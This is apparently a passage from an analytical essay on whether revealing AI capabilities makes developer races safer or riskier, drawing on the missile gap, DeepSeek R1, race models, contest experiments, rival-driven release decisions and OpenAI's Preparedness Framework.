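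American analysts could see that the Soviet Union kept testing its first ICBM, the SS-6, and reasonably assumed that it would deploy the missile widely. They didn't know that Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few and wait for a better design. The SS-6 was cumbersome, and its fuel couldn't stay in the missile for long.

By February 1960 the analysts had not identified a single operational Soviet launch site. A working group then examined about 95 suspected locations and could confirm only the test range. Air Force officers argued that American intelligence was missing the sites because spy planes had not covered large areas of the Soviet Union. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, estimated that building the feared missile force would take up to 500,000 construction workers, who would be hard to hide. Both sides were interpreting the same lack of evidence, and their forecasts moved further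 apart. In August 1960 the agencies' forecasts for mid-1963 ranged from 200 to 700 ICBMs, and the estimate containing them had 36 dissenting footnotes.

The higher numbers suited the Air Force, which stood to gain from a large Soviet threat, and John F. Kennedy, who used the Air Force's figures in his presidential campaign. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than the Americans' belief in Soviet power.

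The search for Soviet missiles caused a crisis of its own when the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May 1960. The plane was on its way to photograph suspected launch sites, and its loss ended such flights over the country. In August 1960 an American Corona satellite returned the first usable satellite pictures of the Soviet Union, and photographs from the following summer showed two ICBM complexes. Meanwhile, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, had reported that the supposedly large Soviet missile force was practically nonexistent.

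In September 1961 the intelligence agencies made a "sharp downward revision" to their estimate of Soviet missile strength in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), a secret document that the State Department's Office of the Historian has since published. They estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers and would have 75 to 125 by mid-1963. The actual number that year was 91. The Air Force still disagreed, and held that the Soviet Union already had about 50 in 1961.

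The missile gap is strong evidence that hidden capabilities lead to large mistakes and that better information can correct them, but it doesn't show that secrecy was the only cause. A 1968 talking paper in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* attributed the alarm largely to the surge in Soviet missile tests and space flights from 1957, which anyone could see. The combination of visible success and a hidden missile force frightened Americans. A rival's released models and hidden capabilities may similarly frighten an AI developer.

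### The build-up after the gap had closed

The American build-up continued after officials learned that the Soviet Union was not ahead, which suggests that misperception was not driving it. In an interview in the National Security Archive, McNamara said he needed about three weeks to learn that the claim of a Soviet lead was wrong. The new Kennedy administration nevertheless tripled the rate at which it built Polaris missile submarines and doubled the production capacity for Minuteman ICBMs. It kept to these plans after it received the satellite pictures, and McNamara defended them as a hedge against a future Soviet build-up. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers and 656 launchers on Polaris submarines.

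McNamara's later explanation of the American build-up supports the case against secrecy. In another interview in the National Security Archive, he said that officials didn't know what the Soviet Union intended, so they planned for everything it could build in seven years. It built less, and the United States ended up with "more than we needed". He thought this excess prompted a massive Soviet build-up. Officials knew from satellites how many missiles the Soviet Union had in 1961, but not how many it would have in 1968.

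McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, remembered the decision differently. In a passage quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2011), a blog on nuclear policy, he wrote that McNamara had chosen 1,000 Minuteman missiles as "a number that Congress would find acceptably large". McNamara couldn't show that this number was strategically necessary. On this account, better information about Soviet missiles would have made little difference, because McNamara chose the figure for domestic political reasons.

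The Soviet reaction is harder still to blame on secrecy. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the US deputy defence secretary, publicly described how far ahead the United States was. Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba the following year, and many historians count his exposed weakness among the reasons. The Soviet Union also began a long effort to catch up. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, part of a volume of declassified estimates, says that American analysts failed to recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed US missile numbers. Their forecasts now tended to be too low. Soviet inferiority was real, and making it public may have added to the danger.

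### DeepSeek, January 2025

American observers made the opposite mistake and underestimated Chinese AI. In May 2024, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt said that the United States was probably two or three years ahead. The US government had restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and many people expected this to preserve the lead.

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. DeepSeek published the model's parameters for anyone to download, along with a paper describing its training. R1 scored 79.8% on a set of difficult mathematics competition problems, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, which had become generally available the month before. DeepSeek had also reported that the final training run of V3, the model underneath R1, cost about $5.6 million.

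A week later, on 27 January, Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use, lost nearly $600 billion in market value, a record for one company in one day. President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor" and that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. Members of Congress proposed restrictions on Chinese AI, and in April the government began requiring licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for sale to China under the earlier rules.

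Some of the alarm arose because many people took the $5.6 million for the whole cost of catching up, although DeepSeek had stated that it left out earlier research and experiments. Dario Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that month that V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older, and that its lower cost roughly fit the existing trend. He used the episode to argue for stronger export controls.

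This surprise is hard to blame on secrecy. DeepSeek had shown a preview of R1 in November 2024 and published the V3 cost figure in December. Schmidt said publicly that month that China had caught up remarkably in the previous six months. Anyone who followed the field closely could have seen this information, but most investors and politicians didn't follow it closely. Publishing a capability does little to prevent panic if people don't pay attention until a dramatic release.

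The effect on safety is less clear than the effect on speed. OpenAI released its o3-mini model four days after Altman's message, but it had already announced a release at about that time. The Trump administration revoked its predecessor's main order on AI safety on the day R1 appeared, before anyone in Washington had reacted to the model. Still, Altman's promise to bring releases forward counts against Kokotajlo's belief that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could, because it implies that OpenAI could have been moving faster.

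### When the hidden race is close

Germany in 1944 and the Soviet Union in 1960 were weaker than their rivals feared, so learning the truth earlier would have reassured those rivals. DeepSeek was stronger than most Americans believed, and news of its progress led rivals to pursue it. Secrecy can therefore protect safety when the truth is alarming. In the race model with public information, an exact tie is the worst case.

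The two companies that each thought they were five months behind were in that position. If they had revealed their capabilities to each other, both would have been relieved to find that they weren't losing, but they would also have learned that a small cut in precautions might put them ahead. Which discovery would affect them more depends on how they had been behaving. Companies already rushing to close an imaginary five-month gap might slow down, but the same news could start a race between companies that had privately assumed they were safely ahead.

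*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays from Perry World House, includes debate among international security experts over whether the ambiguous period before AGI or the competitive race itself poses the greater risk. A developer could end the ambiguity by revealing how strong its unreleased models are, but it usually doesn't know what its rivals believe about those models, so it can't be sure whether the truth would calm or alarm them.

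## The case that the effect depends on the gap and the prize

News about a rival may calm or alarm a developer, depending on how far apart the two are and how much a small lead is worth. Emery, Park and Trager (2022) modelled this idea in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, with firms or states racing to build a transformative AI. A 2023 journal article by Emery (now publishing as Emery-Xu) and colleagues applies nearly the same mathematics to states racing for any powerful and dangerous military technology.

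### A race that luck can decide

The rules are those of Armstrong and colleagues' model with two competitors, except that the better performer no longer wins for certain. If its performance (capability minus safety) is higher by d, its odds of winning are

exp(m × d) to 1

where exp is the exponential function and m is decisiveness. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows without limit the old winner-take-all rule returns.

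If two competitors are equally capable, but one takes every precaution and the other takes none, their performances differ by 1. The reckless one then wins with odds of 55 to 1 at m = 4 and about 400 to 1 at m = 6, so cutting corners brings a large advantage even in the middle of the scale.

### Level rivals and distant rivals

In the public-information case, suppose a competitor wins with probability P and has safety s, while its rival has safety r. If it cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mP(1 − P)ε. Each extra win is worth s − (1 − e)r, the difference between its own expected payoff from winning and from losing. The cut costs it Pε, because it would have won with probability P anyway and now does so less safely. Gain and cost balance when

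m(1 − P)(s − (1 − e)r) = 1

unless safety reaches its ceiling of 1 first. For two level rivals, P is 1/2 and r equals s, which gives

s = 2/(me)

Equally capable rivals with an enmity of only 0.01 took no precautions in the winner-take-all race, but they would now keep every precaution unless m was above 200.

The table gives the solutions for an enmity of 0.9.

| Decisiveness (m) | Lead in capability | Leader's safety | Runner-up's safety | Leader's chance of winning | Risk of disaster |
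|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 50% | 44% |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 66% | 33% |
| 4 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 81% | 11% |
| 7 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 50% | 68% |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 74% | 51% |
| 7 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 85% | 13% |

Revealing capabilities can therefore either raise or lower the risk of disaster. At m = 7, two competitors who discover that they are level keep less than a third of full safety, and the race ends in disaster about two times in three. If they discover a lead of 0.96, the leader can keep almost complete safety and still win most of the time, so the risk falls to 13%.

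Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the second effect as competitors competing less when their capabilities are far apart. At this level of enmity, though, the improvement comes entirely from the leader. The runner-up takes fewer precautions than it would in a level race, and this matters less only because it seldom wins. At an enmity of 0.5 and m = 7, the runner-up's safety instead rises from 0.57 in a level race to 0.64 when it is 0.96 behind.

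### How the ranking changes with decisiveness

A developer deciding whether to favour openness doesn't know which of these situations it will reveal, so comparing openness with secrecy requires averaging over all possible pairs of competitors. The next table shows this comparison for a maximum capability (μ) of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, the values that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot. The figures for m = 4 and m = 7 come from the working paper's appendix, and the others follow from the model's formulas.

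| Decisiveness (m) | Risk, private information | Risk, public information |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 36% | 31% |
| 7 | 45% | 47% |
| 20 | 45–49% | 55% |
| Unlimited | 49% | 49% |

(The appendix lists an enmity of 0.2 beside its figures. This looks like a slip, because at 0.2 the risk with public information would be below 6% for both values of m.)

When decisiveness is very low, cutting corners barely improves anyone's chances, so competitors take every precaution whatever they know. As decisiveness rises, private information is at first more dangerous than public information, but public information becomes more dangerous at about m = 6. Having no information is never riskier than either.

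The order changes because luck affects the two cases differently. When luck matters more, danger rises because weak and reckless competitors win more often, but it also falls because each competitor gains less by cutting corners. With public information the second effect is strong, since level rivals double their safety whenever m halves, up to the ceiling. With private information a weak competitor can't tell whether its rival is just ahead or out of reach, so it keeps cutting corners in races it has little chance of winning, and when luck matters more, it sometimes wins them.

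This explains why the finding differs from the 2013 one. Armstrong and colleagues studied only the last row of the table, where near-ties are most dangerous. In that row, public and private information are almost equally harmful at these values of μ and enmity. Public information does more harm at m = 20, partly because a reckless runner-up can still win by luck.

The two columns differ modestly. Making capabilities public lowers the risk by five percentage points at m = 4 and raises it by two to three points at m = 7. In this model, the risk depends far more on the size of the lead than on whether competitors know it. At m = 7, moving from a level race to a lead of 0.96 lowers the risk by 55 points.

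Only some of these results are proved in general. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that with no information or private information, risk never falls as decisiveness rises. For public information, they prove only that an extremely decisive race is riskier than one decided by chance. They have no general formula for safety with public information, so they compute it numerically, and one example shows that the ranking can switch. The crossing at m = 6 applies to one choice of μ and enmity. The 2013 formulas already gave cases in which public information is safer even when the winner takes all.

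In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager tentatively conclude that public knowledge of capabilities seems to help, at least in the early, uncertain stages of a technology. They also caution against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

Emery-Xu and colleagues change another assumption. In the 2013 model only the winner's precautions matter, but a losing developer's AI could also cause a disaster. If the loser's precautions count too, each competitor bears less of the harm from its own carelessness and takes more risks. At the highest enmity, competitors with no information choose half as much safety when both sides' precautions count equally as when only the winner's do, provided the ceiling doesn't bind. Cutting carbon emissions poses a similar problem, because each country is tempted to leave the effort to others.

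### Four cases from the Cold War

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical cases. They use the missile gap as an example of a large but hidden difference that led to a dangerous build-up, and the space race as an example of rivals who were close and knew it. The United States had not treated its satellite programme as urgent until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. It then hurried, and after a failed launch that December it reached orbit in January 1958.

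South Africa is an example of a small gap that stayed secret. It assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without setting off a race. Argentina and Brazil knew they were far behind the nuclear powers and stayed out of the competition, although they had the technical ability to join it.

These cases fit the model's predictions about who will race, but they provide little evidence about how careful the racers were. They also have other explanations. South Africa's neighbours, for example, had no nuclear programmes to speed up.

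### A rival who is only a little behind

A clear lead may be less reassuring if the competitor behind can act before the leader finishes. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), studies two states that always know each other's progress and decide in each period whether to deploy a technology or wait. Waiting gives each state a chance to learn more, and a state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk. Until then, a state with knowledge to spare can deploy a weaker version that it understands well. The laggard has no knowledge to spare, so it must either wait or take a risk by deploying the best version it has.

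A laggard that is far behind gives up, because even a gamble would probably fail. A laggard whose gamble has a reasonable chance of success is more dangerous. If it caught up, it could achieve the same performance with a safer version, so closing the gap might reduce the risk. Stafford and colleagues compare this with a footrace in which runners cheat when they are just far enough behind to need a shortcut.

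They show that, under some further conditions, the outcome depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that the laggard's gamble would end the race, whether in victory or disaster. If this product is very small, nobody deploys anything risky. At moderate values, an even race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader, and at high values the reverse is true. These results describe the safest equilibrium the two states could reach, so real competitors might do worse.

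The states in this model can always see each other, so it offers no direct comparison between openness and secrecy. It does give some reason to doubt that revealing a gap will calm both sides. A bitter rival may gamble if it learns it is slightly behind, but stop if it learns it is hopelessly behind. Stafford and colleagues consider whether other countries should help the laggard catch up or the leader pull away, but they suggest that reducing enmity may work better than either.

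### How decisive a lead in AI might be

The argument that a small lead could settle the race begins with self-improving AI. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) compares the race for transformative AI with the race for the first atomic bomb, in which almost having a weapon was worth little, and contrasts it with later nuclear stockpiling, in which one more warhead made hardly any difference. Stafford and Trager cite an argument from the 1960s that a machine able to improve itself might quickly gain abilities that are hard to comprehend. Whoever controlled it might then dominate everyone else. They acknowledge that such rapid improvement isn't guaranteed, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last. But they add that even nearer-term advances in surveillance, cryptography and autonomous weapons could upset the balance of power.

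How developers make progress matters too. Emery and colleagues thought a race would be more decisive if transformative AI came from running known methods on more computing power, because the competitor with the most resources would probably win. If success depended on finding an unknown algorithm, luck would matter more. Erratic progress could therefore make a race safer, but would also make the technology harder to predict.

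The main evidence against a decisive lead is how quickly followers match it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag of open-weight models at about three months in October 2025, and it was little changed in early 2026, at four months. According to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, DeepSeek's V3 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o came out. A company whose advantage lasts less than a year has to keep improving its models to stay ahead, and its competitors can sell good products in the meantime.

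Other measurements give longer leads. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives a historical range of 6 to 18 months. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated a lag of 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity, one of the fields where a military advantage is most plausible.

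A short lag between released models doesn't prove that a lead is harmless. If the race has a finish line, a follower that stays four months behind reaches it four months late. A leader that had automated its own research might use those months to extend its lead.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three AI companies competing for a commercial prize. The paper applies the same kind of contest function to the dates on which they reach a very advanced AI. In its main scenario, a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. A company a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three are level. By the same formula, a four-month lead over a single rival gives a 57% chance.

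The two models share a function, so one can convert Gan's figure to Emery-Xu and colleagues' scale. If taking every precaution delayed a company by a year, m would be about 0.9, low enough for competitors who know each other's capabilities to take every precaution at the values used in the second table. For m to reach 6, the precautions would have to delay a company by more than six years, or each month would have to matter nearly seven times as much. On this reading, public information becomes the more dangerous case only if the race is far more decisive than Gan assumes.

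But Gan didn't measure this sensitivity, and instead set it at the value that would lead the three companies to spend half their computing power on research. The race in Gan's model is also very dangerous despite the low decisiveness. The main scenario assumes a 75% risk of catastrophe at full speed. Halving the sensitivity lowers the risk to 49%, and doubling it raises the risk to 81%. Every company's research adds to the danger, but each company counts only a third of the danger it adds, so a small advantage is enough to keep them racing. Emery-Xu and colleagues' main model leaves out this source of risk.

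Decisiveness may also change as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and it was hard to know what extra effort would achieve. By 1942 American and British officials could forecast the remaining work much more accurately. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the race became more decisive as this uncertainty shrank, and that the United States then put more emphasis on speed. If AI follows the same course, disclosure could help early on and become dangerous near the end.

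Their model assumes that both sides know how decisive the race is. Real developers may disagree about this, and each will act on its own estimate. A developer that believes automated research will soon produce a lead no rival can close has a reason to cut corners on safety now, even if that lead turns out to be worth little. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid progress can raise the risk in this way.

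## How competitors behave when they learn where they stand

Whether knowing more about rivals' capabilities makes a race safer depends partly on how competitors act once they know their position. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a leader that learns it is well ahead becomes more careful, while the runner-up often becomes less careful. Other models predict that a laggard will give up, or that it will gamble before giving up. Researchers have tested some of these predictions on volunteers playing for money, and a few episodes since late 2025 show how AI companies reacted to news about each other.

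### An AI race played for £2

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an experiment, run between June 2024 and July 2025, in which pairs of strangers played two companies in a technological race. The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. The main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 players.

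In each round, both players simultaneously chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned a player more immediately, whatever the other player did. The table shows a player's earnings from one round.

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
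| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. After that, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so players could not plan for the final round. Whoever had taken more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

Unsafe choices carried a risk, but only for a player who won or tied. That player's chance of a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race, was

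maximum risk × share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the pair. At 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything. The loser kept the earnings from each round and faced no risk.

| Maximum risk | Players | Unsafe choices after round 1 | Expected earnings if both always choose Safe | Expected earnings if both always choose Unsafe |
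|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 59 | 7 |

At the two higher levels of risk, a pair who were always careful could expect to earn far more than a pair who never were, yet players chose Unsafe more than half the time. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted more caution at 90% than at 60% but found no difference. A preference for risky gambles, measured before the race, didn't predict Unsafe choices either. Players in the 10% group chose Unsafe somewhat more often, but the researchers added that group later, and 69% of it came from South Africa, compared with 23% and 43% of the other two. The gap was no longer statistically significant once they adjusted for nationality and other differences between players.

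### What players did when ahead or behind

After their main predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han searched the data for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to do what their rival had just done. They estimated that a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 70% of the time after the rival had done so.

Some of this apparent imitation may come from how the pairs formed. Two reckless players who happen to be paired will both keep choosing Unsafe without copying each other. In the preregistered analysis, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, the estimated effect of the rival's move is less than half as large and narrowly misses statistical significance.

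The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Fernández Domingos and Han report that players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, but the size and even the direction of this effect depended on the previous round. If both players had just chosen Safe, the estimates imply that a player who would choose Unsafe half the time when level would choose it about 57% of the time when one step behind and 43% when one step ahead. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. If a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates imply that they were slightly more likely to choose it again when ahead than when behind. Across all situations, leaders were, if anything, a little less careful.

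A player could only get ahead by choosing Unsafe more often than the rival, so leaders were the more reckless players to begin with. This could hide a tendency to relax after taking the lead. The researchers warn that their results are associations and don't establish cause and effect. Randomly giving some players a head start would have separated the effect of leading from the habits that produced the lead.

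Fernández Domingos and Han then simulated a population of players who each used one of four simple strategies and tended to switch to whichever earned more. Some always chose Safe and some always chose Unsafe. The rest opened with either Safe or Unsafe and then copied their rival's last move. Always choosing Unsafe did best when the maximum risk was below about 20%. Between 20% and 60%, players did best by opening with Unsafe and then copying, and above 60% by opening with Safe and then copying.

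Always choosing Safe was never stable, even at a maximum risk of 90%. A rival could choose Unsafe once, copy its opponent's Safe moves from then on, and win the whole prize by half a step. In a race of nine rounds, that rival would face only a 10% chance of a setback.

The simulation matched the volunteers' behavior only when earnings had a weak influence on the simulated players and those players often switched strategies at random. None of the four strategies depends on who is ahead, so the simulation can't confirm that falling behind makes people reckless.

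Every player could always see both sides' last moves, earnings, accumulated risk and progress, so the experiment can't show whether transparency makes a race safer. The researchers do list transparency among the policies that might stop competitors from matching each other's unsafe behaviour, and suggest testing it. The players could also see how carefully their rival was working, which AI developers rarely can. If players really were copying their rivals, they were responding to conduct, and learning about a rival's capability might affect them differently.

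The risk in the game also fell only on the player who took it. A player who was going to lose anyway had nothing to lose by choosing Unsafe, whereas a developer that is behind in a real AI race might cause a disaster that harms itself as well as others.

### Laggards who give up

Economists who study research races have usually expected a competitor who is clearly behind to stop trying. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, compares a patent race to a running race in which running faster hurts more. A runner who starts far behind may decide the effort is futile, which lets the leader slow down.

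In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), Vickers and his colleague Christopher Harris turned this idea into a model in which two firms take turns to pay for progress towards a finishing line, and each always knows where the other is. They found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and that competition affects the winner only in the first stage, if at all. The other firm gives up because it knows that the leader would outdo any effort worth making.

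In this model, whether a firm is "far enough ahead" depends not only on how close it is to the finish but also on how much each firm values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress. A developer who cares much more about winning could therefore discourage a rival whose technology is further along.

The result holds only if luck plays no part. Vickers also studied a version like a tug-of-war, in which effort only raises the chance of progress. In that version, the firms compete hard when they are close. Once one gains a lead, both ease off, but neither stops completely.

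A delay in seeing a rival's progress can keep a trailing firm in the race. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, models a race in which each firm can stand still, take one step, or take two at more than twice the cost of one. Each firm knows what its rival had done by the end of the previous period, but not what it is doing now. Near the finish, if the firms are level, both take two steps at a time. A firm two or more steps behind gives up, and the leader slows to one step at a time.

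A firm one step behind still has a chance, because it may catch up before the leader notices. Suppose the prize is worth 10, one step costs 1 and a sprint costs 3. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. If only the follower sprints, they tie, and each has an even chance of the prize. In equilibrium, each firm sprints 40% of the time, the leader to guard against a tie and the follower to try for one. The rest of the time, the follower gives up. If the leader could see the sprint as it began, it could respond in time, and the follower would have no reason to try. Fudenberg and colleagues find that as the delay in seeing a rival's moves shrinks towards zero, only firms that are exactly level keep competing.

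This gives advocates of transparency some support from outside the AI literature, because a shorter observation lag ends the contest sooner unless the firms are tied. But these models are about spending, so they don't show whether a leader with no active rival would use the spare time for safety work or simply save money.

They also don't let the laggard gamble. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) adds risky moves to a research contest and finds that a laggard tries long shots while the gap is smaller, however poor their returns, and drops out once the leader has a substantial lead. The same laggard may therefore gamble at one distance from the leader and give up at another, as in Stafford and colleagues' model of states.

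Whether a leader relaxes can also depend on what it sees of its rival's progress. *Chasing Contests* (2024) models a leader who is inclined to put off work while a chaser tries to make a first breakthrough. A leader who can't see the chaser's progress grows more suspicious over time that the breakthrough has happened, and eventually starts work. A leader who can see it is reassured as long as there is no breakthrough, so it waits longer, but it starts earlier if it learns of one.

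### Experiments that change what players learn

Volunteers in research contests put in less effort when behind, although they don't give up as readily as the simplest models predict. In the laboratory experiment *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, players with complete information invested most when tied, less when ahead and least when behind.

Goel, Yan and Zeidel (2025), in *Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, varied what players learned about their rivals. They gave 180 students at NYU Abu Dhabi 40 dirhams a game to bid for a prize of 20 dirhams, in two stages. The higher total bid won, but both players paid what they had bid, just as companies pay for research whether or not they win. Between the stages, the students learned one of four things about the rival's first bid:

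- the exact amount
- whether it was higher or lower than their own
- whether it was at least 5 dirhams
- whether it was at least 10 dirhams

Each student played five games under each rule, with a new opponent every time. Across the four rules, the two players together paid an average of 7.0% to 8.7% more than the prize was worth. The differences between rules were no larger than chance would produce, which fits the researchers' theory that feedback doesn't change total spending.

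The gap between the players did affect who kept going. Goel and colleagues' estimates imply the following second-stage behaviour for a student who had bid nothing in the first stage and then learned the rival's exact bid.

| Rival's first bid | Chance of giving up | Average second bid of those who continued |
|---|---|---|
| 0 dirhams | 18% | 10 dirhams |
| 5 dirhams | 36% | 14 dirhams |
| 10 dirhams | 48% | 15 dirhams |

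When laggards learned of a gap, more of them quit, but those who stayed spent more, partly to make up the deficit. Leaders bid only slightly less. With a lead of 10 dirhams over a rival who had bid nothing, they bid another 8 or so on average, compared with about 9 when the two had started level.

Under every rule, the students learned something about their rivals, so these results compare kinds of feedback and don't test openness against secrecy. The students could lose only money and had no safety precautions to cut. Goel and colleagues note that two earlier experiments on public leaderboards had contrasting results. The experiments give little reason to expect that publishing exact scores instead of a simple ranking would make competitors try harder overall, but they don't show how it would affect safety.

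### A rumour about a mathematics problem

AI companies seldom explain why they sped up, but OpenAI did in September 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to the problem of whether the standard equations for fluid motion can break down. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. On 1 September, OpenAI had heard rumours that someone had solved two of them, and it set its unreleased model to work on all the open ones that same day.

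The model ran as a large team of agents, with about 10,000 working at once in the group that found the solution. That group finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI said it was also prompted by a sudden improvement in a model it had been training since 28 August. Altman's explanation, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), was more casual. He had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem, and said "we were curious if ours could do it too".

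The rumour concerned Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who were collaborating privately. It was wrong about their result, which solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI, which had been trying to match the rumoured advance, says that it believed they had solved Navier–Stokes until it contacted them, after completing its own proof.

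Buckmaster disputes part of this history. According to Scientific American, he says OpenAI apparently already had a team on the problem, and alleges that it switched to the approach he and Alpöge were using after it learned of their work. OpenAI says its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before publication, and that it gave different groups of agents every version of the problem. The rumour redirected an existing effort in Buckmaster's account and helped start one in OpenAI's, but in both the company responded to news of a rival within days.

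Axios' reporter found it striking that OpenAI spent millions of dollars' worth of computing chasing a breakthrough that others seemed close to making. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) treats the episode as documented evidence that a company will respond competitively to signs of a rival's progress. That is a fair reading of how the effort began, but the improved model might have led OpenAI to try the same problems soon anyway. The episode is also poor evidence of cutting corners on safety, because OpenAI says it kept the monitoring and isolation it uses in all tests of its frontier models, and Buckmaster's allegation concerns the mathematics and who influenced it.

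### Releases hurried by a rival

A company may also change a release date in response to a rival's product. In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI after Google released Gemini 3. Newswav's *OpenAI rushes out new AI model after ‘code red’ declared* reported that OpenAI had moved GPT-5.2 from late December to as early as 9 December to keep pace with its rivals. The model came out on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1 and at most about three weeks ahead of the reported original schedule.

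In a memo obtained by The Information, Altman claimed that GPT-5.2 was ahead of Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests. By that account, OpenAI was behind only in the models it had made public, and it caught up by releasing one it already had. This is a different reaction from speeding up research, and it briefly made OpenAI's relative position clearer to everyone else.

The reports don't show how the earlier release date affected safety. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told Fortune (2025) that the company released models only when it was confident that it had followed its safety protocols. This assurance comes from a participant, and outsiders could check it only if they knew which tests OpenAI had planned for the weeks it cut. OpenAI had also responded to a competitor this way before Google, when Altman promised faster releases after DeepSeek's R1 appeared that January.

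Anthropic apparently felt similar pressure in September 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) cited three unnamed sources who said the company was considering releasing a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum after the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Amodei had recently called for the whole industry to slow down. But Anthropic was also preparing to go public, which gave it another reason to want a strong product on the market. Considering a release is also weaker evidence of competitive pressure than changing a release date.

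Broader claims about the rivalry rest on inference. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that generative AI might not have boomed so quickly without the two companies' competition, but nobody can test this directly. In a narrower case, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its unreleased Mythos Preview model could find serious software flaws, and OpenAI soon expanded its own programme giving selected users access to cybersecurity tools. Ding notes that public records can't establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

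All these cases involve a company that sped up or thought about doing so. Journalists notice a hurried launch, but a company that learned it was comfortably ahead and spent an extra month on testing would have little reason to announce why. The public record therefore probably overstates how often companies speed up compared with how often they slow down.

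## Company safety rules that depend on what rivals do

Frontier AI developers publish safety policies that set out which precautions a model needs once it becomes dangerously capable. Some of these policies let the precautions depend on what competitors do, so a company that misjudges a competitor can take more risk than it should without breaking its own rules.

### When OpenAI may loosen its safeguards

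The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model with Critical capability creates an unprecedented route to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development too.

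OpenAI's framework includes a clause on *marginal risk*, the risk a company adds to what others already create. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for a kind of capability if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival offers a High or Critical system of that kind without comparable safeguards. Strict filters on OpenAI's models would then prevent less harm, because a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack, for example, could go to the rival. OpenAI must first judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to show that they are stronger.

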